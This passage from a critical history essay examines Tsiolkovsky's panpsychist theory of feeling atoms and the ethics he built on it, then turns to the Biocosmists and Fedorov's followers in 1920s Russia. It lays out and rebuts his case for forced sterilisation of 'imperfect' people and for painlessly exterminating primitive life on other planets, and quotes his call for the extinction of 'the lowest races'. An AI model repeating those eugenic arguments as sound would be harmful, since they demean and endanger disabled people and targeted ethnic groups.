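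Tsiolkovsky borrowed much of this. The best-documented source is Haeckel, whose books he owned and who also thought atoms had a primitive kind of sensation. Hagemeister adds Gustav Fechner, a German physicist and philosopher who thought that plants and planets have minds. Fechner's book on life after death came out in Russian in 1915, but the evidence that Tsiolkovsky used his work is mostly that their ideas are similar. Carl du Prel contributed more to the theory's cosmic setting than to its account of atoms. He thought a higher form of life might replace humans on Earth, and that the inhabitants of another star might have begun the history of life in the cosmos.

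Some theosophists taught that a "permanent atom" passes from one incarnation to the next. This is the closest match to Tsiolkovsky's wandering atom, and he could easily have met the idea, because a theosophical press in Kaluga had been publishing since 1905. His atom differs in one important way, which is that it keeps nothing from the earlier lives whose results the theosophists' atom carries with it.

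### The second Ivanov

In *Scientific Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky used a thought experiment to argue that feeling belongs to the particular matter in a body, not to its form. He imagined that nature or human skill had produced an exact double of a man called Ivanov from other matter. If someone hurt the double, Ivanov would feel no pain, and if the double were happy, Ivanov would be no happier. Tsiolkovsky also held that if someone could remake Ivanov's matter into Petrov and then into Klimov, the same matter would feel throughout, and only the name it gave itself would change.

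The experiment shows that copying a man's form does not extend his point of view to the copy, but it leaves open what a point of view depends on. Each Ivanov has his own working brain as well as his own atoms, so someone who thinks that feeling belongs to the activity of a brain would also expect two separate sets of feelings. Deciding between these views would require replacing Ivanov's atoms while keeping his brain running, which ordinary metabolism does all the time.

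Tsiolkovsky thought that a body renews its atoms hundreds of times in a life, so a child's atoms are not there to feel its adolescence. He found this comforting because it meant that a person need not fear the agony of dying, which other atoms would feel. He considered the sense of having been one person since childhood an illusion, like the apparent movement of the stars.

Tsiolkovsky held that memory lies in the structure of the brain and does not travel with the atoms, so newly arrived atoms "remember what they have not experienced". His atoms keep no trace of their former owners, whereas Fedorov had hoped that the scattered particles of the dead did.

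Most people would draw the opposite conclusion from metabolism. A man who expects a painful operation next year has good reason to dread it, even though few of the atoms now in his body will still be in it then. This is a strong objection to any theory that implies he has no reason to.

### One life made of many

Subjective continuity is Tsiolkovsky's claim that an atom's separate lives join into one felt life, because the gaps between them are not felt. He wrote a chapter on the continuity of sensations as early as 1923, in *On Soul, Spirit and Cause*. His fullest argument, in *Scientific Ethics*, begins with sleep. Ten hours of deep sleep pass like a second, and in a faint no time seems to pass at all. He reasoned that time exists only for the living, so the ages an atom spends in rock or gas count as zero. He also left out life in a plant, or in any part of an animal other than the brain,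 because he considered it so close to non-existence.

He gave no figures, but an example shows how the count works. Suppose an atom spends three periods of fifty years in brains, with two billion years in rock between one period and the next. By an outside clock, just over four billion years pass from the start of the first life to the end of the third. On Tsiolkovsky's count the atom has had a single life of 150 years. (By his own account of metabolism it would stay in each brain for months at most, but shorter stays add up in the same way.)

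The quality of this life depends on the brains the atom happens to enter. It may be lucky or unlucky over three lives, but over an endless series its average experience approaches the average for the whole universe, provided that atoms mix freely. If brains everywhere are happy nine-tenths of the time, the atom, like every other, will be happy for about nine-tenths of its felt life. An atom that cared only about itself would therefore want all the brains in the universe to be happy.

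This average is taken over brain matter rather than individuals, because a larger brain has room for more atoms. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, so an atom is more than three times as likely to be in it. The average also leaves out the time an atom spends outside any brain, so a longer wait for a good brain doesn't lower it. An atom is therefore better off in a universe with a few happy animals and no unhappy ones than in a crowded universe where most animals are happy.

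Tsiolkovsky admitted that atoms do not mix freely in the short run. Gravity holds the atoms of the dead on Earth for billions of years, so their next lives will probably be on Earth, and its state matters to them first.

Tsiolkovsky was extremely optimistic about the universe as a whole. He supposed that each of a million billion suns has at least one planet fit for life, and he compared the ages of planets to the ages of people. At any moment, far more people are at least a year old than are only a minute old. He reasoned that the Earth's ten thousand years of history are likewise a moment in the life of a planet, so nearly all inhabited planets must be mature, and he believed that life on mature planets is perfect. He estimated that about one inhabited planet in a billion is immature, like ours.

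The comparison assumes that intelligent life usually survives and that it improves as it ages, and nobody knows whether either is true. The conclusion also makes the reader's own situation very unlikely. If nearly all conscious life belonged to perfect beings, an atom's chance of being in an imperfect human would be one in a billion or less. Tsiolkovsky could answer that some atoms have to be here, but being here is much less surprising if the perfect worlds do not exist.

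### Can the gaps be ignored?

Two lives of an atom do not become one life just because the atom feels nothing during the two billion years between them. When a sleeper wakes, the same brain resumes with its memories and habits, which connect the evening to the morning. Nothing of the kind survives between two of an atom's lives.

Tsiolkovsky also was not entitled to set the gaps at zero, because his case for panpsychism depends on the claim that feeling never falls quite that low. In *Citizens of the Universe* he compares the feeling of the simplest particles to a speck of dust that nobody bothers to weigh, but over billions of years even tiny amounts of feeling add up. If an atom in rock feels a billionth as much as an atom in a brain, the four billion years in the example equal four years of ordinary life. If it feels a millionth as much, they equal four thousand years and far outweigh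 the 150 years in brains. Gottlieb and Fischer similarly argue that an electron's experiences, however poor, could continue without a break for as long as the universe lasts, and that their total could far exceed a human lifetime's.

### How small feelings could make one mind

Tsiolkovsky imagined separating an animal's cells and keeping them alive in a suitable medium. He reasoned that each cell would then be a feeling creature, so it must have felt something while it was part of the animal. Even if he was right, this does not explain how many small feelings become one mind. William James described the difficulty in 1890. If twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence, however close together they stand. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and Morozov considers it the main unsolved problem for panpsychism.

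Tsiolkovsky usually answered by comparing an animal to a well-run state. He said an animal appears to be one being because a single brain controls it, as a single government controls the state. He granted that this appearance is false and compared it to a French king's belief that he was the state. But a single government explains only why a state acts as a unit, not how anyone could feel what all its citizens feel together.

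The comparison with a gramophone record suggests another answer. If an atom in a brain feels whatever the animal feels, the small feelings do not need to combine, because each atom receives the whole experience. But a human brain contains roughly a hundred trillion trillion atoms, so Ivanov's toothache would have that many sufferers, each of them a simple particle with an experience as complicated as a man's. Tsiolkovsky never chose between these accounts, but his hopes for the atom require this one, because an atom with only its own faint feeling would gain little from being in a happy brain.

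Some solutions that panpsychists now discuss are incompatible with his system. In one, small subjects fuse into a large one and cease to exist while they belong to it. Ivanov's head would then contain one mind, but no feeling atom to enjoy his life. Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, describe a related result in integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how closely the parts of a system work together. A water molecule might be conscious while it floats in the air and lose its separate consciousness on entering a brain. Tsiolkovsky believed almost the reverse, that an atom feels little until it enters a brain.

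### Why should an atom's future matter to a person?

The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky read Tsiolkovsky's booklets eagerly but was not consoled. According to Hagemeister, Zabolotsky objected that the immortality of matter does not satisfy a person who wants to go on living as an individual.

Tsiolkovsky's best reply is that a person can suffer without knowing who he is. Ivanov may dream that he is Petrov, or a bear, and the fear in the dream is still Ivanov's. Morozov retells a more forceful example from the philosopher François Kammerer. A man wakes every night, paralysed and in agony, and after two hours falls asleep again and forgets it. His suffering is still terrible, and he would have good reason to dread the coming night. So a person can have reason to care about an experience that he will not remember and that will not remind him of his present life.

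But the man in the example has the same body and brain at night as in the day. An atom that leaves Ivanov for Petrov takes nothing that made Ivanov who he was. Ivanov's enormous number of atoms will also scatter, some to happy brains and some to unhappy ones. If he asks what will happen to him, Tsiolkovsky can only give him an average over all of them.

Another problem with Tsiolkovsky's appeal to self-interest is that, by his own account, the one who acts is never the one who benefits. He told readers that anyone who harms another creature harms himself in a future life. Only a whole organism can understand this advice and act on it, but the organism will not survive to benefit. The atom that does survive cannot read, plan or choose.

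Other panpsychists have tried to derive concern for everyone from self-interest. Roelofs and Kuske discuss the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, who asks in what sense we might all be one. Being parts of the same whole, or having the same basic nature, gives nobody a reason to be unselfish, because one part can still benefit at another's expense. Selfishness would be irrational only if everyone were literally the same person, and she finds that panpsychism gives this claim moderate support at most. Tsiolkovsky claimed instead that every atom will eventually take part in every kind of life. This would give the atom a reason to care about everyone, which a person would share only if the person were the atom.

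A reader can drop the appeal to self-interest and still care about the suffering of others. Petrov's pain is bad whether or not any of Ivanov's atoms will feel it. That is a good reason for Ivanov to prevent it, but then the idea that atoms wander from body to body adds nothing to the argument.

### Do atoms matter morally?

If atoms feel, they may have interests. Many philosophers accept sentientism, the view that a being matters morally if and only if it is conscious. Sentientism and panpsychism together imply that every particle in the universe matters morally. Morozov calls this the normative problem for panpsychism and examines four possible solutions, but he finds none fully satisfactory.

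A panpsychist can say that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, and that particles have neither. But if pleasure and pain can arise from parts that lack them, perhaps all consciousness can arise from parts that lack it, which weakens the case for panpsychism. A panpsychist can also say that particles have only ingredients of experience, which nobody feels until they combine in a brain, but this doesn't explain how someone who feels them comes to exist. A third option is to base moral status on how a creature judges its experiences rather than on how they feel. Morozov objects that if a slime could feel pain but not think, torturing it for fun would still be wrong. The last option is to accept that morality extends to lifeless things, as the Manichaeans did when they held that ploughing a field hurts it.

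Roelofs and Kuske are less worried, partly because it is hard to read any feeling into what a particle does. Two electrons repel each other, which might mean that closeness is painful to them or that moving apart is pleasant, and nothing in their behaviour favours either reading. Roelofs and Kuske think this ambiguity may be some evidence that electrons feel neither pleasure nor pain.

Gottlieb and Fischer think electrons would plausibly matter if panpsychism were true, and might matter a good deal, but they doubt that anyone would have to act differently. For example, when an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, both disappear in a flash of radiation. Whether this is bad or good for the electron would depend on whether the rest of its life would have been good or bad, and nobody could find that out.

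Tsiolkovsky's theory has practical consequences because he thought he knew what is good for an atom. In his view, an atom feels what its host feels, so it does well in a happy animal and badly in a miserable one, and people can affect which kinds of animal exist. The claim that an atom feels what its host feels is the least supported part of his metaphysics, since it requires every atom in a brain to share the experience of the whole. He still relied on it to conclude that the kindest thing to do for imperfect creatures is to prevent them from having descendants.

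## Tsiolkovsky's case for eliminating imperfect life, 1916–1935

Tsiolkovsky argued repeatedly for eliminating imperfect life during his last twenty years. The fullest versions of the argument are in *Scientific Ethics* and in *What Is to Be Done on Earth?* (1928), a typescript that he corrected by hand. He restated it in May 1935, four months before his death, in the essay *The Cosmic Philosophy*, which a Soviet magazine printed in 1981.

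### The argument

Put together, these texts give the following argument:

1. After my death, my atoms will become part of other living beings and feel what those beings feel.
2. Suffering anywhere in the universe may therefore become mine.
3. It is in my interest not to suffer.
4. It is therefore in my interest that no suffering exist anywhere, and no unreason, which causes suffering.
5. Imperfect beings suffer and make others suffer, while perfect beings do neither.
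6. Imperfect beings should therefore cease to exist, and perfect ones should multiply.
7. Inflicting pain along the way would defeat the purpose, so the process has to be painless.

Tsiolkovsky called this morality an expression of the purest egoism. The first four steps of his argument rest on subjective continuity, his claim that an atom's separate lives join into one felt life, and anyone who rejects that claim has no selfish reason to accept the rest. But even a reader who accepts it can reject step 5, which Tsiolkovsky hardly defended. He assumed that intelligence, power and happiness rise and fall together, and so that eliminating suffering and eliminating inferior creatures were the same task.

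The English translations obscure part of this assumption. They list "unconscious" creatures among those that must be eliminated, which is puzzling, since a creature that feels nothing cannot suffer. The Russian word is *nesoznatel'nyi*, for which "unenlightened" would be a closer translation. In *What Is to Be Done on Earth?* Tsiolkovsky explained that conscious beings are those who understand that life should be directed towards perfection and the end of suffering. A person could therefore count as imperfect for failing to share his view of the purpose of life.

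In *Ethics, or the Natural Foundations of Morality*, Tsiolkovsky rejected ending all life as a way to end suffering, an idea he attributed to the German philosopher Schopenhauer. He wrote the book in 1903 after what he called tragic events (his son Ignaty had killed himself the year before) and revised it several times. He argued that life would start again, go through the same ages of animal pain, and produce thinkers who again chose extinction, and that this would repeat for ever. He also thought the death of one planet would achieve nothing, because its atoms would go on to live elsewhere. In 1928 he added that people on Earth cannot count on the inhabitants of other planets to behave better than they do, since those inhabitants could reason in the same way.

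The reply about life starting again is a good one if life arises easily, because a dead universe would have nobody to prevent it. But the reply justifies only enough guardians to prevent that. Tsiolkovsky wanted the human population to grow about a thousandfold, because he thought only then would people be masters of the Earth.

### Care without children

Tsiolkovsky proposed that imperfect people on Earth be allowed to marry but not to have children, so that they would quietly disappear over time. He ruled out killing them, whether directly or through hunger or humiliation, because he believed this would plunge the world into evil. He wanted society to look after them and satisfy all their harmless wishes.

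Tsiolkovsky decided that this would not be a torment. He argued that wives would escape the pains of childbirth and husbands the distress of watching them, and he said that many people dream of having no children. Those who badly wanted to be parents could adopt orphans or children from large families, or become teachers. He preferred to operate on women because he believed that castration disfigures young men, while women bear the operation easily.

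He was wrong about the surgery. Sterilising a woman meant opening her abdomen before antibiotics existed, and removing her ovaries brings on early menopause. Since the 1890s, surgeons had been performing vasectomies, a minor operation that leaves the testicles in place.

In *Scientific Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky wrote that selection causes no suffering among perfect beings because they have no parental instincts. That reason does not apply to people who have them, and by offering adoption he conceded that some would feel the loss of not having children of their own. They would also know the reason, and it is hard to see how a society could tell a couple that they are unfit to have descendants without humiliating them, which he had forbidden.

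Tsiolkovsky insisted that people would use force only against those who used it themselves. But he classed having a child without society's permission as violence, since an unhappy child might reproach its parents for its birth. Society could respond by isolating the offenders and depriving them of offspring. The freedom he promised therefore did not extend to having children, the decision that mattered most to his programme.

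Tsiolkovsky wanted the best people to have as many children as possible. Selected men would father children with other men's wives, if both spouses consented, and one man might father children by thousands of women. Tsiolkovsky described this as the "right of the first night" without the despotism. He thought artificial insemination would be better still, because it would spare the husbands' feelings and waste less of the selected men's semen.

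Tsiolkovsky wanted higher animals, like people he considered imperfect, to be cared for but not allowed to reproduce. He thought lower animals that feel little and do harm could be destroyed "without any ceremony".

### Clearing other planets

*Scientific Ethics* recounts as history how perfect beings on other planets kill primitive life. The oldest civilisations take over their own solar systems, remove any primitive life they find there, and then travel to other suns. Some of the planets they reach have only bacteria and slugs, while on others life has advanced as far as reptiles. In each case they end that life painlessly and settle the planet themselves. Tsiolkovsky compared them to a gardener who pulls up weeds to make room for vegetables, and called this work their chief moral act.

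In *The Cosmic Philosophy*, Tsiolkovsky asked, "Is this good, is it not cruel?" He answered that without intervention, animals would go on tearing at one another for millions of years. Perfect beings would end this suffering within a few years, or even days, and replace it with happy and intelligent life, which he judged millions of times better.

The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because life in the wild contains a great deal of pain. But in the *Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky had tentatively guessed that happiness and sorrow roughly balance among the Earth's animals. If so, then unless suffering counts for more than happiness, killing the animals would achieve little by itself, and nearly all the benefit would go to the beings that replaced them.

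In the English translation of this passage, the perfect beings destroy primitive life "as much as possible without suffering", which wrongly suggests that they destroy as much as they can. In the Russian text they destroy it "as far as possible without torment", so the qualification applies to the pain. Tsiolkovsky had promised an entirely painless end in 1930, but by 1935 he allowed that there might be some suffering.

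Tsiolkovsky never explained why the perfect beings don't prevent births on these planets too. The most likely reason is that a reptile can't foresee a sudden death and so dies without fear, whereas people who knew that the imperfect were being killed would live in terror. This makes his two policies consistent if felt suffering is all that matters. It also means that his argument contains no objection to killing people painlessly and without warning.

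### The infants and the planets

Tsiolkovsky argued that these perfect beings exist by using his comparison of planets with people, few of whom are newborn at any moment. In *Scientific Ethics* he assumed one human birth every second, so that at any moment one person on Earth is no more than a second old, 60 are no more than a minute old, 3,600 no more than an hour, 86,400 no more than a day, and about 31 million no more than a year.

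Tsiolkovsky put humanity's historical life at 10,000 years, about twice the span of written records, and took this to be one hundred-millionth of the Earth and Sun's remaining life. That implies a future of a trillion years. The same fraction of a seventy-year human life is about 22 seconds, which would make humanity a newborn.

The figure for the future is much too high, since astronomers now give the Sun about five billion more years. Ten thousand years is one part in 500,000 of that, equivalent to about an hour and a quarter of a human life. Humanity would still be very young, so the mistake weakens the argument only slightly.

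A more serious problem is that the argument depends on civilisations surviving. If one civilisation arose every year and each lasted a trillion years, there would eventually be a trillion at any time, and only 10,000 of them, or one in a hundred million, would be less than 10,000 years old. If each instead destroyed itself after 20,000 years, there would be only 20,000 at any time, and half of them would be as young as ours. Infants are a small share of the human population because most of them live for decades, but most civilisations may not last.

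The argument also depends on enough time having passed. Tsiolkovsky thought the universe had no beginning, but astronomers now date the Big Bang to about 13.8 billion years ago. Some planets may be billions of years older than the Earth, but none is a trillion years old. Age also doesn't guarantee progress. In the same booklet, Tsiolkovsky remarked that some organisms on Earth, such as bacteria, had stopped at a very low stage of development, and a whole planet might do the same.

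In 1928 and 1935 Tsiolkovsky used a better argument, which needs only one advanced planet. Some planet must be the first to master spaceflight. If its inhabitants multiplied quickly, they could settle the others before life there had developed far. The argument still assumes that they could cross the distances between stars and would want to. It also implies that they should have taken over the Earth long ago, and he had to explain why they had not.

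### Why the perfect beings left the Earth alone

His explanation was that they leave a few planets to develop by themselves. In *Scientific Ethics* he put the share at perhaps a billionth, while in *What Is to Be Done on Earth?* he wavered between a billionth and a trillionth. Of his million billion inhabited planets, a billionth would be a million and a trillionth would be a thousand. (One English version of *The Cosmic Philosophy* says a million billion billion, which is a billion times too many.)

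According to Tsiolkovsky, the perfect beings spare these planets because even perfect life declines in places and needs renewal. The advanced planets may be ahead only because they are older, and a planet that develops late might bear better "fruit". He considered the Earth one of the promising planets and wrote that it does not suffer for nothing.

Tsiolkovsky admitted that it was strange for the Earth to have such a rare fate, and called it improbable but beyond doubt. He was sure of it because he had already concluded that perfect beings ruled nearly everywhere else. He had no separate evidence for the Earth's exemption, but needed it to reconcile his theory with the only inhabited planet anyone had observed.

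The exemption also conflicts with step 4 of the argument, which requires that no suffering exist anywhere. Tsiolkovsky replied that the suffering on the spared planets is as hard to notice as a speck of dust on a snow-white field. This is a reasonable answer for an atom that averages its experience over endless lives. But it replaces the ban on suffering with a test that weighs harms against benefits, and the same test should apply to the planets that the perfect beings clear. The Earth once had only bacteria, and much later it had reptiles but no people. If the perfect beings had applied their usual rule at either time, humans would not exist. Tsiolkovsky did not say how they tell a promising world of reptiles from a hopeless one.

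According to *Scientific Ethics*, higher beings watch over the spared planets and sometimes secretly correct their inhabitants' mistakes. If that fails and they foresee nothing but suffering, they painlessly destroy all life on the planet, as a writer tears up a manuscript he is unhappy with. Tsiolkovsky accepted that higher beings might kill all humans, although he forbade humans to kill one another.

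*What Is to Be Done on Earth?* is more reassuring. Tsiolkovsky argued that if the Earth had been marked for destruction, the higher beings would have acted earlier, when it had only lower forms of life. Now that its inhabitants had suffered so much, he thought, rational beings would not let that suffering go to waste. This is the sunk-cost fallacy, because continuing does not undo past suffering. His argument would be stronger if he meant that humanity was now close to success.

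The exemption protects a line of descent in which the people alive today are only a stage. In *The Cosmic Philosophy*, Tsiolkovsky predicted that after a billion years nothing imperfect, "like modern plants, animals and man", would remain on Earth. Five years earlier he had been willing to keep the plants, since they hardly suffer.

### Measuring a person's worth

In *What Is to Be Done on Earth?*, Tsiolkovsky calculated a person's value by multiplying together their health, breadth of mind, true understanding of the universe, and the agreement between that understanding and their conduct. If each quality is scored from zero to ten, someone with three tens and a zero is worth nothing, while someone with four twos is worth sixteen. Tsiolkovsky himself concluded that a kind and healthy person with a mind as weak as a sheep's has a value of zero.

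For Tsiolkovsky, true understanding meant, more or less, agreeing with his book *Monism of the Universe*. A brilliant scientist who thought that atoms feel nothing would rate poorly by this standard. Elsewhere in the same text he was more modest, writing that he was certainly not the wisest person on Earth and that people should find whoever was and let that person correct him.

Tsiolkovsky's argument begins with suffering, but his formula for a person's worth has no factor for happiness. A cheerful person with a severe learning disability would score close to zero, while a clever, healthy, merciful person in despair would score well. If only feeling mattered, an atom would be better off in the cheerful person's brain. His rules on crime have the same fault, since he wanted to end the family lines of murderers but exempted murderers who were useful to humanity.

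### Rule by the best

The judges would be the people Tsiolkovsky considered the best, and he spent years working out how to find them, starting with his 1916 booklet *Grief and Genius*. Mironova's *The Socio-Political Ideal of K. E. Tsiolkovsky* (2024) describes the booklet's plan for small settlements of clever, honest, meek and hardworking people. The most gifted would gradually emerge and guide the rest. Because living conditions would be good, the settlements would multiply quickly and eventually unite everyone on Earth. Siddiqi takes the booklet as a sign that Tsiolkovsky was tentatively interested in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity through selective breeding.

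By 1928 the plan had become an electoral system. Communities of 100 to 1,000 people, small enough for everyone to know everyone else, would elect their wisest members. Half would govern the community while the other half lived together in a community of the second rank, and the two halves would regularly change places. The second-rank communities would elect members to the third rank, and so on through six ranks to a single president of the Earth. Men would elect men and women would elect women, so that sexual attraction would not sway the vote. Tsiolkovsky imagined that advanced planets already had such presidents, with others above them for solar systems and groups of suns.

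Tsiolkovsky thought an ordinary voter could not recognise a Newton or a Marx, but could recognise someone a little wiser than himself. Repeating the choice at each rank would bring the outstanding people to the top. To guard against despotism, he would have required officials to spend half their time among the people who had elected them, and only those people could remove them. This is a safeguard against leaders who oppress their own voters.

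Under Tsiolkovsky's scheme, the higher ranks would have more children and the lower ranks fewer, and members of the higher ranks could marry only people of similar rank. Voting would not protect people whom the voters despise. Tsiolkovsky himself believed that crowds had often destroyed great people because they mistook greatness for crime. If people misjudge one another so badly, they should be very reluctant to decide whose descendants will never exist, because they cannot correct the mistake later.

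### Race and eugenics

In a version of the *Ethics* that he finished in 1918, quoted by Siddiqi, Tsiolkovsky wrote that he did not want to live the life of a Black person or an Indian. He concluded that the good of any atom, even one in a Papuan, "requires the extinction also of the lowest races of humanity", along with the most imperfect individuals of every race.

This does not follow even from his own premises, because he had begun to judge people by their rank instead of their suffering. He described what he himself would dislike but gave no evidence that the people he named were unhappy. If some were unhappy because of hunger or colonial rule, food and independence would help their atoms at least as much as extinction would.

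Tsiolkovsky pursued the thought far enough to ask, in one chapter title of the *Ethics*, whether everything on the globe should live and improve, "or only the one best human". The next chapter title is about the reproduction of a single pair of people. In 1928 he added a note saying that the book reflected his thinking in 1903 and that he had since moved forward, but he did not say which views he no longer held. *What Is to Be Done on Earth?* and *Scientific Ethics* rank individuals, not races.

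Tsiolkovsky continued to advocate eugenics. Siddiqi, citing Hagemeister, quotes a 1928 booklet in which he called for a "battle against the procreation of defective people and animals". Mironova quotes an August 1932 manuscript in which he proposed gradually and peacefully excluding the unhappy, the stupid and "cripples" from society by forbidding them to reproduce. Four years earlier, Tsiolkovsky, who was nearly deaf himself, had wanted the blind, the deaf and the disabled to write their own laws.

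Many educated people of his time held similar views. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and the United States Supreme Court upheld a similar law from Virginia in 1927. Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a law passed in 1933. Russian scientists founded a eugenics society in 1920. In 1929 the Soviet geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky proposed inseminating women with the sperm of selected men, each of whom might have a thousand children or more. Tsiolkovsky had set out a very similar scheme the year before.

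Tsiolkovsky justified sterilisation by appealing to the interests of atoms, including those in the people he wanted to sterilise, whereas eugenicists generally appealed to the health of a nation or race, or to the cost of caring for the disabled. His argument let him describe sterilisation as a benefit to the people sterilised. He was gentler than many eugenicists, since he opposed punishment and wanted generous care for people he considered imperfect. But victims find a policy harder to resist when it is presented as being for their own good, because their objections seem to prove that they don't understand what is good for them.

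### Critics and admirers

Nikolai Gavriushin, a Moscow philosopher, wrote the foreword to the first printed edition of *The Cosmic Philosophy* in 1981. In 1992 he published a critical article on Tsiolkovsky, which came out in English as *The Cosmic Route to "Eternal Bliss"* (Gavriushin, 1995). The subtitle of the Russian original refers to "the mythology of technocracy". Siddiqi names Gavriushin as one of the few Russian commentators to have investigated Tsiolkovsky's racism and eugenics. Siddiqi thinks these ideas need a deeper reckoning, especially because the revival of cosmism has taken a nationalist turn.

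Siddiqi also writes that Tsiolkovsky advocated the "extermination" of imperfect plants and animals. The word fits what Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings do on other planets and what he wanted for harmful lower animals on Earth, but he planned for the higher animals, like imperfect people, to live out their lives in comfort.

Sympathetic readers put more weight on Tsiolkovsky's hopes for human unity. Valentina Alekseeva's *K. E. Tsiolkovsky: The Philosophy of Cosmism* (2007) is the main sympathetic monograph in Russian. Mironova draws on it for the view that Tsiolkovsky wanted to join isolated individuals into a single whole, first on Earth and then in the cosmos. Alekseeva calls his system "panlogical", with no room for anything spontaneous, destructive or unknowable. A critic could use the same description, because Tsiolkovsky wanted to phase out the people who did not fit the system.

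Mironova also quotes V. V. Lytkin, who emphasises that Tsiolkovsky considered the division into classes, estates and castes the main defect of modern society. Tsiolkovsky wanted everyone to have land of equal value and every office to be open to anyone who could win the votes, so he was not simply an elitist. But his marriage rules would have worked against ending these divisions, because if people of high rank marry one another and have most of the children, rank will tend to become hereditary.

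Mironova accepts that Tsiolkovsky's conclusions were radical and his society very selective, but she defends him on the grounds that spaceflight once seemed utopian too. Rockets proved him right about physics, but their success has no bearing on whether anyone should carry out his social plans. Karulina (2024) observes in *The Problem of the Ideal Society in the Cosmic Philosophy of K. E. Tsiolkovsky* that scholars have hardly studied these plans.

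Tsiolkovsky made the elimination of imperfect life the chief moral act of perfect beings, so his admirers cannot treat it as a lapse. The introduction to a 2007 Russian edition recommends his thought to readers who want to promote tolerance, although the edition includes the essay in which these beings clear inhabited planets of imperfect life.

### Without the feeling atoms

One can share Tsiolkovsky's concern about suffering without accepting panpsychism. That concern is a reason to cure diseases, feed people and perhaps intervene in nature, where lions eat gazelles alive. It does not support ranking lives by intelligence, because a creature's intelligence does not determine whether it is happy or wretched.

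Tsiolkovsky claimed that elimination benefits those eliminated, because the matter of a dead reptile would go on to enjoy life in a better body. If matter feels nothing, this claim fails, because the reptile is dead and a different creature is happy. Anyone who still wants to replace the reptile has to argue that a world with happier inhabitants is better even if the original ones gain nothing, as modern versions of the replacement argument do. Tsiolkovsky never had to defend that position, because he believed that the same atoms were present before and after.

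Without Tsiolkovsky's claim that atoms can feel, his two methods, killing and preventing births, raise different objections. Killing deprives a creature of whatever good its future would have held, with no compensation. Preventing a birth deprives no existing creature of its future, so couples who choose not to have children need no cosmic theory to justify their choice. Forcing childlessness on people who want children still harms them, and they could no longer expect their atoms to enjoy the result.

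## Immortality and spaceflight in Soviet Russia, 1917–1961

Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky could do little about death or space travel except write about them. After the revolution of 1917, a few people in Russia tried to go further. The Bolsheviks promised to remake society with the help of science, and for most of the 1920s they still tolerated small presses and eccentric societies. One group demanded immortality as a human right. Another tried to win support for Fedorov's common task of resurrecting the dead. A physician exchanged blood with younger people to try to slow aging. None of them achieved what they wanted. But in 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human into space, and many writers have since credited cosmism with that success.

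### The Biocosmists

The Biocosmists were anarchist poets and artists who came together around 1920. According to Atlas Obscura, they recognised two basic human rights, to exist and to move freely, and thought neither should expire. The first right amounted to immortality and the second to freedom to travel anywhere in the universe.

Their leader, the poet Aleksandr Svyatogor, set out the reasoning in the twelve clauses of *Our Affirmations*, a text of the early 1920s that appeared in English in 2015. He argued that social evils have two causes. The first is death, which restricts people in time. Fear of it makes them timid and dishonest, and leads to private property and to conflict between nations and classes. The second is attachment to a home, a state or a race, which restricts them in space. He thought that even socialist internationalism was narrow by the standard of the universe. He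 concluded that ending death and settling space were a single task, and that overthrowing capitalism was a necessary step towards it.

The weak point is the claim that property and conflict come from death. People who never died could still want more than their neighbours, and they would have much longer to accumulate property and would never leave it to heirs.

Svyatogor also called for resurrection, but his reason differed from Fedorov's. He wanted it as a safeguard, because people who no longer aged could still die in accidents. He wrote that it would also give new life to people who had lived before, but he did not mention owing them a debt. He called his movement's relationship with religion "irredeemably negative". *The Immortality of Man and Bodily Transformations*, a study of the group's writings, interprets his attack on the "doctrine of fathers" as a rejection of Fedorov. By "fathers"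 Svyatogor meant the founders of anarchism, though his aims did differ greatly from Fedorov's.

In practice, the Biocosmists mostly published. In 1922 they ran two short-lived journals, *Biokosmist* in Moscow and *Bessmertie* (Immortality) in Petrograd, and filled them largely with poems against death. They also published a 14-page poem about anabiosis, or suspended animation, which they hoped would preserve people until science could do more for them. They founded a "Creatorium" and joked in their manifesto, *Biokosmizm*, that the ignorant would hear "crematorium". In the manifesto they also declared themselves ready to go to the shipyards where biocosmic ships would be built.

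Lenin died on 21 January 1924. Siddiqi reports that the Biocosmists then announced a programme to resurrect him, and cites a statement that Svyatogor and two others placed in the government newspaper *Izvestiia* six days after his death. They had no method for resurrecting him. The group did not last much longer, and it had little influence even on the space enthusiasts of the 1920s. The authorities later sent Aleksandr Yaroslavsky, who had led the Petrograd branch and written the poem on anabiosis, to a labour camp on the Solovetsky Islands and shot him there in 1930.

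### Fedorov's followers

Fedorov's own followers were fewer and quieter. The most active was Aleksandr Gorsky (1886–1943), a poet and musicologist in Moscow. He worked with the economist Nikolai Setnitsky (1888–1937) and the philosopher Valerian Muravyov (1885–1930). Their circle included the painter Vasily Chekrygin and Aleksei Brusilov, the best-known Russian general of the First World War. Many were also interested in theosophy and the occult. They remained believers, but Siddiqi finds that by the 1920s they were most excited by the idea that science could carry out Fedorov's plan.

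After years of war and famine, these men doubted that scientists had any right to confine themselves to theory, or artists to making beautiful objects. According to the essay in e-flux, they proposed that religion would supply the ideal, art would give it a form and organise science around it, and science would direct everyone's work towards transforming nature and raising the dead. Chekrygin drew a series of sketches on the resurrection and the migration of people into space, for the frescoes of a Cathedral-Museum of the Common Task. He died in 1922, aged 25, and nobody built the cathedral.

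Muravyov expected medicine, chemistry and genetics to combine into an art of redesigning people, which he called anthropotechnology or "anthropourgy". The new bodies would live on sunlight, move at great speed without machines, feel gravity less and act at a distance. He also imagined groups of people creating new human beings together, as an orchestra produces a symphony, in place of what he called "unconscious birth".

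This last idea departs somewhat from the teaching of Fedorov, Muravyov's teacher. Fedorov also thought birth was blind, but he wanted to use the power to create people to bring back the dead. A new person designed by a team repays no debt to any ancestor and would compete with the resurrected for room. Muravyov's new human being is closer to Tsiolkovsky's perfect ones, although Muravyov did not propose to eliminate anyone to make way for it.

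The circle's practical achievement was keeping Fedorov's name in print. In the late 1920s Gorsky published a small edition of a book about him, probably the only book on Fedorov that decade. Setnitsky, who worked for a railway in Harbin, China, reprinted parts of *The Philosophy of the Common Task* there. In December 1928 *Izvestiia* marked Fedorov's centenary with a short article. It reported that the writer Maxim Gorky had quoted Fedorov to Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of state, as saying that freedom without command over nature is like freeing peasants without giving them land.

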